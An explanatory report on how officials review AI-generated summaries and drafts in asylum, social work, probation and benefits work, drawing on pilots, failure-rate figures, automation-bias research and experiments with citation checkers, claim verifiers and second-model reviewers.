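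An AI summary could save Home Office officials time without replacing a full reading of the asylum interview transcript. According to Tuckett, asylum interviews last about two hours. If an interpreter repeats everything, the transcript contains about one hour's speech, or 9,000 words, which takes 38 minutes to read. Officials with a summary spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, enough to read it once with some time to spare. Those without one spent 72 minutes, almost enough to read it twice. Officials may interview someone and write the decision later, and users told the evaluators that the summary served as a refresher, so it could replace a second reading or the work of making notes.

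*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the best reply. The pilot measured time spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that officials read it instead of the transcript. Even if it replaces only a second reading, officials may miss something, because someone who already knows how the interview ends can notice that an answer on page 40 changes the meaning of one on page 6, as Mr Hale's last answer did.

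Officials also have reasons to skip even the first reading. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered Tuckett's survey in July 2025, 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity of output, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets that month. Norris says that quality checks assess whether the official considered every document submitted, but the routine target is to check only 2% of decisions.

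The figures are consistent with officials having read the full transcripts, but the pilot did not establish that they did. The Home Office could find out by asking officials about details that are in the transcript but missing from the summary. If officials with summaries answered as well as those without, critics would have much less to object to.

Reading all the evidence is also different from checking the summary against it. Alsherif and Deen say that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to make this check, which is compatible with what the minister told Parliament. An official who has read the transcript carefully can ignore the summary, but the risk returns if she copies a sentence from it into the decision. Checking the summary as well would take up most of the time saved, since tracing 20 statements at a minute each takes 20 of the 23 minutes.

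Summaries would be quicker to check if they included references to the transcript. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED the tools only help caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information". The summaries in the pilot had no page numbers, which made them poor navigation aids.

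### Failure rates since the rollout

A week before the rollout, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates by citing the 9% from the pilot. The figures from live use are worse. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%, according to Illingworth. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of these failed it, which is 15% of the original 203.

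These percentages are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%. The campaigners who obtained the figures say they do not know exactly how the specialists tested the summaries, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The sample may not have been random, and the specialists may have become stricter. But the standard for failing a summary looks more lenient than in the pilot, when missing information was enough for a specialist to remove one.

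In live use, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or lower for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail a summary by itself. An omission could still lead to a fail, because a specialist could judge a summary not useful if it left out the reason for the claim. Illingworth therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that an omission cannot fail a summary. A summary with a smaller omission, such as one of two detentions, could more easily pass.

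The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked. Nobody outside the Home Office knows the true share, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The group used an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, which looks too high because Tuckett reports that only about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025. If there were 20,000 summaries, the share would be 1%. At either share, most summaries now reach officials without the specialist check that every summary had in the pilot.

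Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 15% of summaries are unfit for use, officials must have seen far more than seven bad ones. Perhaps they did not notice the faults, or they read the transcript instead and saw no need to report a summary they had ignored. Applicants cannot report bad summaries because the Home Office does not tell them about the tool.

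The Open Rights Group also found that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The minutes saved in the pilot have therefore not produced a visible gain in output, but the figures don't show that the tools slow officials down, because staff turnover and policy changes also affect them. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspector may investigate the tools next year.

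### AI note-taking in social work

Social workers usually attend the conversations that AI tools summarise for them, so they can check the notes against what they heard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers and managers for a study of how social workers use these tools. The interviews took place at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

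Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers met the tools "with enthusiasm", and that many already felt the benefit of the time saved. Parker (2026), who works at the institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care. An official who is not typing can also look at the person speaking, which matters when the subject is a child's safety.

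The researchers also heard about serious errors. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British charity's account of the findings, mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. Such a warning could change how every later professional treats the person. Tracing should catch it quickly, because the reviewer will look for the passage in which the person spoke of suicide and find none. A summary that leaves out a real mention of suicide is harder to catch and probably more dangerous.

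The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the AI tool wrote, but differed widely on how reliable it was and on what being the "human in the loop" involved. These differences matter if they affect how carefully social workers check the output. A note about a changed appointment needs less checking than an assessment of a child at risk, but if two social workers would check the same note differently, the accuracy of a family's file depends on which of them has the case.

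The study relied on interviews, so it does not show how often the tools make errors or which checking habits catch them. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute has called for research into how much oversight is needed. Until that research exists, a manager can at least decide which notes need the full two-way check and allow time for it. Some social workers also worried that the tools removed their professional judgement and voice, which is a good reason to have them write the assessment themselves, even where a tool has drafted the account of the conversation.

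### The probation service's tool

The probation service of England and Wales uses AI summaries on a far larger scale, but much less is known about how it checks them. Its tool, Justice Transcribe, had summarised over 150,000 meetings by 12 February 2026. By 14 September the total had passed 1.5 million, and more than 12,000 probation officers had the tool, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

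The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that the tool had saved 25,000 hours by February. Officials multiplied the number of meetings by an assumed saving of ten minutes each, rather than measuring the time saved. They call the result illustrative and say that it does not account for the quality of the summaries. The August update used the same ten minutes for 1.2 million meetings and arrived at 200,000 hours. Neither release gives an error rate or the time officers spend checking the summaries.

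An earlier pilot reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5, according to the Ministry of Justice. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the notes. A National Audit Office case study published in October 2026 estimated that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *England*.

Reading the full transcript of a half-hour meeting would take about 19 minutes, nearly twice the time the summary is assumed to save, so probation officers are unlikely to do it every time. For a routine meeting, a more realistic minimum is to write a short list of points before opening the summary. If someone mentions a new address, a threat or a missed treatment session, the officer should compare the summary properly with the recording.

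The ministry is also testing the technology on interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help judges decide on a sentence. Practitioners are to review and refine the draft notes, one of several inputs to the report. They should check the notes against the recording before writing the report, because the judge sees only the report and cannot tell what the notes left out.

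## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

Reviewers who have the source open and enough time to read it can still approve a false statement, partly because of automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021), which examines responsibility for decisions made with algorithmic advice, describes this bias as a mental shortcut in which people follow the system instead of looking for more information.

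*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that the bias leads people either to act on wrong advice or to fail to act because the system gave no warning. In the invented interview with Mr Hale, a reviewer would make the first kind of error by accepting that he had looked for private flats, and the second by not asking about his health because it was missing from the summary.

Reviewers also lose attention when errors are rare. Suppose one statement in 200 is wrong and each statement takes half a minute to check. The reviewer spends an average of 100 minutes for each error she could find, and for 199 of every 200 statements she would have got the same result by approving them unread. If she starts to skim, she can't tell from her daily work whether she is missing errors, because an error she misses looks to her like a true statement.

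Working conditions also affect how much reviewers rely on a system. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. *Computer Says No* adds that a lighter mental load reduces over-reliance. Most of this research predates generative AI.

### Earlier evidence from the public sector

Three experiments in the Netherlands, carried out before ChatGPT existed, found less blind trust in machines than one might expect. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

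In the second experiment, people followed advice selectively. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, no matter who had made the prediction. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

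The experiments tested whether people defer more to machines than to experts, but someone who accepts wrong advice equally readily from both still lets the error through. Selective acceptance is also a risk for anyone reviewing a summary. Mrs Berg's caseworker, for example, accepted a sentence that fitted her memory.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People cannot reliably tell when to overrule an algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

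Green also objects on political grounds that a rule requiring human oversight can make a bad system look safe enough to adopt, and afterwards gives the agency somebody to blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by facial recognition software. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, said that it had not failed.

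Green wrote mainly about risk scores and predictions. Review of generated text is more likely to work, because a reviewer can look up what Mr Hale said about his landlord but not whether a defendant will reoffend. The political objection still applies in full to generative AI. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use a system for important decisions.

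### An experiment with three aids for reviewers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested which kind of help lets people find errors in AI output. They recruited 162 members of the US public through a website for paid studies. Each participant received a table of AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The five answers per article covered where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

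The model had answered everything correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers as well. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants marked every answer as correct or incorrect, using one of three aids:

- the whole article, which they could search;
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, retrieved by ordinary search software;
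- an explanation by a language model of why the answer was right or wrong.

Each aid went to 54 people. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published averages, as explained below.

| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
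| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the explanation seems a bargain. It nearly halved the time, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But somebody who accepted every answer unread would score 70% on this test and catch nothing. What matters to an office is the catch rate, which follows from two equations. If c is the catch rate and h the share of right answers that people accepted, then:

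accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second from the first removes h and leaves:

c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

If exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%, for the explanation. The same calculation gives 74% for the whole article and 81% for the passages.

Irons and colleagues also chart and test accuracy on the wrong answers alone. People given the explanation scored 1.2 standard deviations below those given the article and 1.8 below those given the passages. These differences roughly match the derived gaps of about 33 and 40 percentage points, given that each person saw only four or five wrong answers. People given the passages outscored those given the whole article by much less, and that difference may be due to chance.

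Participants who were given the explanation were also as confident in their judgements as everyone else, so a manager could not have found out whether they had checked properly by asking them.

The study's design made the explanation look worse than it might in an office. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed it to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway, but they must often have supported one. A tool instructed to look for errors might do better. Officials buying such a tool should ask the supplier what instructions it has been given.

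Other features of the study probably raised the catch rates in all three groups. The researchers discarded an article if the participant had not opened the aid or had finished all five answers in under 30 seconds, and they replaced people who did this repeatedly. The catch rates therefore describe reviewers who at least opened the source. Almost a third of the answers were wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. An office whose tool makes one error in 200 statements should expect lower catch rates.

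The participants were not officials, and nothing depended on their answers. Professionals may take more care, though they also have more work waiting.

The effect of each aid also depended on the type of answer. When the answer was a place or a technology, accuracy was about the same with every aid. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the passages, though this difference may be due to chance. Most official summaries are of this more complex type. Passages are a good way to check a name or a date, but reviewers need all the pages a paragraph draws on to check it.

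### Caseworkers who received wrong advice

The best evidence from people who do this kind of work comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. They work at non-profits that help people apply for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. They do not decide claims, but like benefits officials they apply complicated rules to a person's circumstances.

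Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% for the worst version of the chatbot to 100% for the best.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, scored 57%, and those with the most accurate scored 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots therefore helped on average, but these averages don't show how caseworkers did when a suggestion was wrong. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion.

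| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy the most on easy questions, where most caseworkers would have known the answer. On hard questions, they lowered accuracy to below the 20–25% expected from guessing.

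These figures also show how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a right suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 45, so the chatbot had to be right at least 45 ÷ (45 + 10), or about 82%, of the time. On hard questions, a right suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away 9, so it had to be right only about 17% of the time. The result for easy questions is based on only four questions, but the comparison suggests offering the tool for unfamiliar rules and not for work that staff already do well.

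Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). They followed a bad chatbot about as often as a good one, and the more often they had agreed with it, the more likely they were to agree again. Years of experience made little difference. Caseworkers who received suggestions took a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for those working alone.

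The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other outside help. The trial therefore shows how well people judge advice from their own knowledge, but gives little evidence of how well they would verify it with the rules in front of them. Many officials also rely on their own knowledge to review generated text when they are busy.

Gosciak and colleagues worry more about people rejecting correct AI advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they rejected so much of its advice. Warnings about AI errors could make this worse. Needless distrust does less harm in document review, where a reviewer who doubts a true statement loses a few minutes looking it up.

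A summary of the developer's report on the project, *Helping the Helpers*, gives the result as an average improvement of 40%. This is presumably a relative increase, since a rise from 49% to 70% is 21 percentage points. An official who read it as 40 percentage points would expect about twice the actual benefit.

### Does real checking use up the time saved?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of much AI-generated work makes no sense even in principle. They write about policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

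Older systems, they say, gave officials a limited result, such as a face match or a risk score, which the official then combined with knowledge of the case that the system lacked. A language model that summarises statements or assesses a risk does the official's own analysis. To find an error in that analysis, the reviewer must either already know the correct answer, in which case she did not need the model, or work it out herself, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. An agency therefore cannot get both the full time saving and the full safety of human judgement.

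The argument is right about omissions and judgements. A reviewer cannot tell whether the summary of a one-hour meeting leaves out something important without knowing what people said, and reading the transcript takes about 38 minutes. An assessment that a child is safe at home is no easier to check. In both cases, a reviewer who has not considered the evidence can judge only whether the text sounds reasonable.

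A reviewer can check many single statements, such as dates, without being able to write the report they appear in. In the Australian experiment, people who had retrieved passages took about half a minute per statement and caught roughly four in five errors.

Checking takes the least effort when something is hard to find but easy to recognise. A model can search a 600-page housing file for the letter in which a tenant reported a broken boiler, and the official then needs only a minute to open the letter and confirm the date, which can save her hours of reading. But if the model finds no such letter, she would have to read all 600 pages to be sure there isn't one, so the search saves her almost no time.

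Checking is also quick when the official wrote the original text herself and used the model to reword it. If she has to read the source anyway, as British asylum caseworkers do, the review adds only the time needed to compare the summary with it, though the tool can then save her time only on writing.

A trial in Colorado gives the argument some support. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report on a tool they built for officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the official edited them. Eight officials worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts.

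The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. It sped up simple cases that were already quick, but in complex cases officials spent as much time editing as the model had saved. Reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI saw no clear difference in quality. All eight officials still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time.

Magesh and colleagues also found that quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those originally sent to claimants in 54% of comparisons, and the originals in 31%. But officials working without the tool during the trial also did better than the originals, probably because they had no backlog to clear or knew they were being watched. An agency that compared the tool only with its own past work would have missed this and declared the tool a success.

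The trial used a small model that could run on the agency's own computers, and it measured drafting, not error detection. At the Central Bank of Ireland, by contrast, staff with AI answered questions about a long report faster, even though they did some cross-checking. Real checking can use up the time saved, as it did in the complex cases in Colorado, but it does not always do so.

Caputo suggests that an agency can evaluate a system once and rely on the result for many decisions, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Relins and Birks would reply that a general-purpose model's results in one setting are a poor guide to its performance in another. An agency could address this by testing the tool on its own cases and repeating the test when the model changes. Even then, an evaluation can show that 3% of summaries omit something material, but it can't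 tell a reviewer which summaries those are.

### Measures that may help

Offices can choose from several measures, but researchers have tested few of them on officials who review generated text.

| Measure | What researchers have found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the output | It can improve decisions in experiments with algorithmic predictions, according to Green | Its effect on officials reviewing generated text |
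| Show source passages before explanations | People with passages caught about twice as many errors as people with explanations, by the calculation above | Showing both, with the passages first |
| Require written reasons | People who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly | Written reasons as a rule for reviewers |
| Plant known errors | Planted errors can measure a catch rate | Whether they keep reviewers attentive |
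| Watch approval speed and override rates | Overriding a system more often does not make decisions better, according to Green | Whether either figure identifies careless review |

**Forming a view first** means that the official writes down what she expects before she opens the output. If Mrs Berg's caseworker had done this after the meeting, she might have written "daughter unsure about stairs, not there much since March". The summary's claim that the family confirmed Mrs Berg could manage would have contradicted that note. A caseworker who did not attend the meeting has to form her view from the recording or transcript, which takes longer.

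The office can ask its supplier to display the source passages beside each statement and to hide any explanation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Relins and Birks caution that a model produces its explanation in the same way as its answer, and that the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

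Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. Staff who override it must justify the decision in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the practices that still need evaluation. It could easily backfire, because a tired official can avoid the extra work by agreeing with the algorithm. A fairer rule would require the same short reason for accepting a statement as for rejecting it, for example "accepted: transcript p. 12, landlord mentioned a sale". The reviewer has to open page 12 to write that honestly. Limiting the rule to the statements on which the decision depends keeps the work manageable.

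**Planted errors.** A manager inserts known errors into some drafts, counts how many the reviewers find, and removes the rest before the drafts go any further. The errors should resemble real ones and include omissions, since a reviewer who can spot an absurd date may still miss a dropped sentence. Letting a planted error reach a case file is worse than not running the test, so someone other than the reviewer has to keep a list of them.

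Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If they find 80 of 100, it is probably between 71% and 87%. Few individuals review enough drafts for a test of that size, so it is better to measure the team. In Gosciak and colleagues' trial, about 37% of the caseworkers failed a question designed to test their attention, but they did not score significantly worse than the others on the remaining questions. This suggests that no one should be judged on a single test question.

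**Training.** Most offices would try training first, but the evidence on it is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, in contrast to the older studies that Green cites. It attributes this partly to training in decision-making and in AI. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the training contributed. Training that includes errors from the office's own tool, with the sources beside them, at least shows reviewers what to look for.

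### Signs that officials approve without checking

The software may have recorded what an official did before she signed. The clearest sign that she approved the output without checking it is that she never opened the source. For example, an official who missed a meeting and approved its summary without opening the recording or the transcript cannot have verified it.

Managers can also look at how quickly officials approve summaries. An official who opens the transcript of a one-hour meeting and approves the summary four minutes later has not read the whole transcript. She may have checked only the passages that mattered, which could be enough for a routine note. A long interval is weak evidence of careful review, since the file may have been open over lunch. Once staff know that a manager tracks review times, some will leave files open on purpose.

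The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or correct. It is informative only when compared with the tool's actual error rate, which the office can estimate by exhaustively checking a random sample. Suppose the sample shows that 10% of summaries need a correction, and one official has corrected 1 of her last 100. If her cases are typical, the chance that so few needed correcting is about 1 in 3,000, so she is almost certainly missing errors. Her manager should find out whether she has enough time and adequate access to the source.

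An override rate that matches the error rate does not prove that a reviewer is doing good work. In the Australian experiment, where 30% of the answers were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 30% at random would have matched the error rate but caught only about 30% of the errors. A manager who sets a target for overrides encourages officials to reject answers just to meet it. The manager would learn more by comparing ten of an official's corrections and ten of her approvals with the source.

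## Using software to check generated text

Software can check every reference and sentence in a draft within minutes, and it does not tire as a human reviewer does. An office can use it to look up references in a catalogue or compare each statement with the source, or it can have a second language model review the whole text. All of these checks miss some errors and flag many things that are correct.

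### Looking up references in a catalogue

A lookup tool automates the first part of the manual citation check:

1. It extracts the reference list from the document, usually a PDF.
2. It splits each reference into title, authors, year, journal and DOI.
3. It searches for the work in scholarly catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
4. It compares the catalogue entry with the reference and reports a match, a mismatch or no result.

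The citation-checking tool never opens the cited work, so it doesn't catch a citation that fails to support the claim. It also raises false alarms by flagging correct citations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. A manual check had found problems in 33 of the references and none in the other 71.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
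|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference. A reviewer who looked up everything it flagged would check 68 references instead of 104, and slightly more than half of the 68 would be fine.

Reference-checking tools misread some PDFs, and the catalogues they search have gaps and incomplete entries. Matching only titles can work better than also comparing authors, journals and DOIs, which gives a tool more chances to report a mismatch, though some of those mismatches are real errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a title search of two large catalogues found 95.1% of the references in a very large set of papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that misreadings rarely affect several references in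 a row, so a reviewer can start with any run of unmatched ones.

Lookup tools would probably raise more false alarms on government reports, which cite laws, audit reports and web pages that scholarly catalogues leave out. For web pages, software can at least test whether each link opens, which would have exposed the dead links in ENISA's reports.

### Comparing each statement with the source

Other tools automate the tracing half of the two-way check on summaries:

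1. Software splits the draft into single statements.
2. For each statement, it searches the source for the most similar passages.
3. A language model judges whether those passages support the statement.
4. The tool marks the statement as supported, contradicted or not found.

The tool cannot detect omissions, because it checks only statements that appear in the generated text. It can also approve a statement that the speaker later corrected, such as Mr Hale's statement about staying with his brother, if the search returns only the earlier passage. It also cannot detect errors in the transcript itself.

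The share of unsupported claims a checker accepts matters more than its overall score. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who both work for the software company CustomGPT.ai, compared two checkers in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, using 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. The checkers were GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, and Jev, a much cheaper specialised model. They tied at about 74% and 73% on the usual score, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. But GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23.2%. GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, which offset its advantage in the score.

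GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims checked, and Jev cost about five cents. Checking a report with 500 claims would cost about $4.50 with GPT-6 Astra, which is very little compared with the cost of an official's time.

Larger tests show similar weaknesses. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran their company's tool and two commercial checkers on 29,320 claims. Used alone, each commercial checker accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

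Checkers also disagree with each other. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated answers on Reddit, one checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%. Dalerci and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether answers were faithful to their sources. The models' agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. An office therefore cannot treat the share of statements a tool flags as the text's error rate.

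The most thorough study of such flags comes from medicine. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each statement against the guidelines and flagged those it rejected, which GPT-5.4 then rewrote. The researchers examined all 606 initial flags by hand and found that only 45–51% were real errors, depending on how the tool searched the guidelines.

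A single run caught 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors that a doctor had confirmed, and three runs together caught 71–80%. The true rates are probably lower, because the 59 include only errors that the tool flagged at least once. Each run cost less than two cents per question, so repeating the check is a cheap way to find more errors.

Letting the software correct the text was riskier. Among the claims still flagged in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and the corrections had introduced 17 of them. When the checker wrongly rejected a true statement, the rewriting model sometimes replaced it with a false one.

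### Asking a second model to review the draft

In the third kind of check, a model receives the whole draft, preferably with its sources, and lists the problems it finds and where they are. A person then reviews each problem. The model can comment on contradictions and weak reasoning as well as individual facts, but a reader cannot tell from its comments what it compared.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 computer science manuscripts. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the images. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

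The models were Pixtral Large, from November 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from early 2025. Anyone can download them, which suits an office that must keep its files on its own computers, but they are far weaker than today's best models.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 357 errors planted in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a review or 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of errors found.

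| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, full instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Instructions help, but the choice of model can matter more. Errors about what a cited paper says were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, the researchers' own tool, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, one of the other systems, could have fetched the papers but never did. Fetching gave no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on much of that literature. A model is unlikely to have been trained on a municipality's case files, so an office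 should use a tool that always opens the source.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again did best, catching 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, which a person has to read. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

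The most recent models do very well at checking calculations. In *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), five of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of planted errors in medical physics calculations and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct ones. Most of the errors were large, and the models received all the input data. Some weaker models did badly when a worksheet left out a necessary step. GPT-6 Luna included the step in 17 of 20 calculations of its own, but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that omitted it.

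Most of a checker's alarms can be false when errors are rare, even if the checker is excellent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong. A checker that catches 99% of the errors and flags 4% of the correct calculations raises 99 true alarms and 396 false ones. Only one alarm in five is real, and an official who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss real ones too.

### Does the second model have to be different?

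In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 Korean-language items written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The items were ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude reviewed its own work in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed the same items.

Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). Claude's first review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, including 35 that both found.

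Song cautions that the experiment does not show whether a different model helps because it catches different errors or because it is a better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

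Song also warns that software matched the comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The software may have undercounted the errors Claude found, since 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English and the answer key was in Korean. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors in repeated runs, so the 56.7% result was at the top of the range, and that pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors. For an office, the most useful detail may be that reviewers other than Claude did better on the tutorials, which are closer to official documents than code is.

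Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An office that uses two models should therefore review anything either one flags, even if the other does not.

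### The Portuguese funding applications

Portugal received about 80,000 claims for reimbursement of energy-saving home improvements. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a tool they built for the officials who check these claims. Applicants enter details such as the invoice amount in a form and upload an average of eleven documents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracts the same details from the documents, and software compares them with the form. The official sees "No Verification Needed" if they match and "Manual Check" if they differ.

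The researchers examined about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. They found that 88% of the tool's outputs were accurate and that 76% of the fields needed no human check. The 76% includes obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, but an official still has to look at the field to notice them, so the share that nobody needs to see is somewhat smaller.

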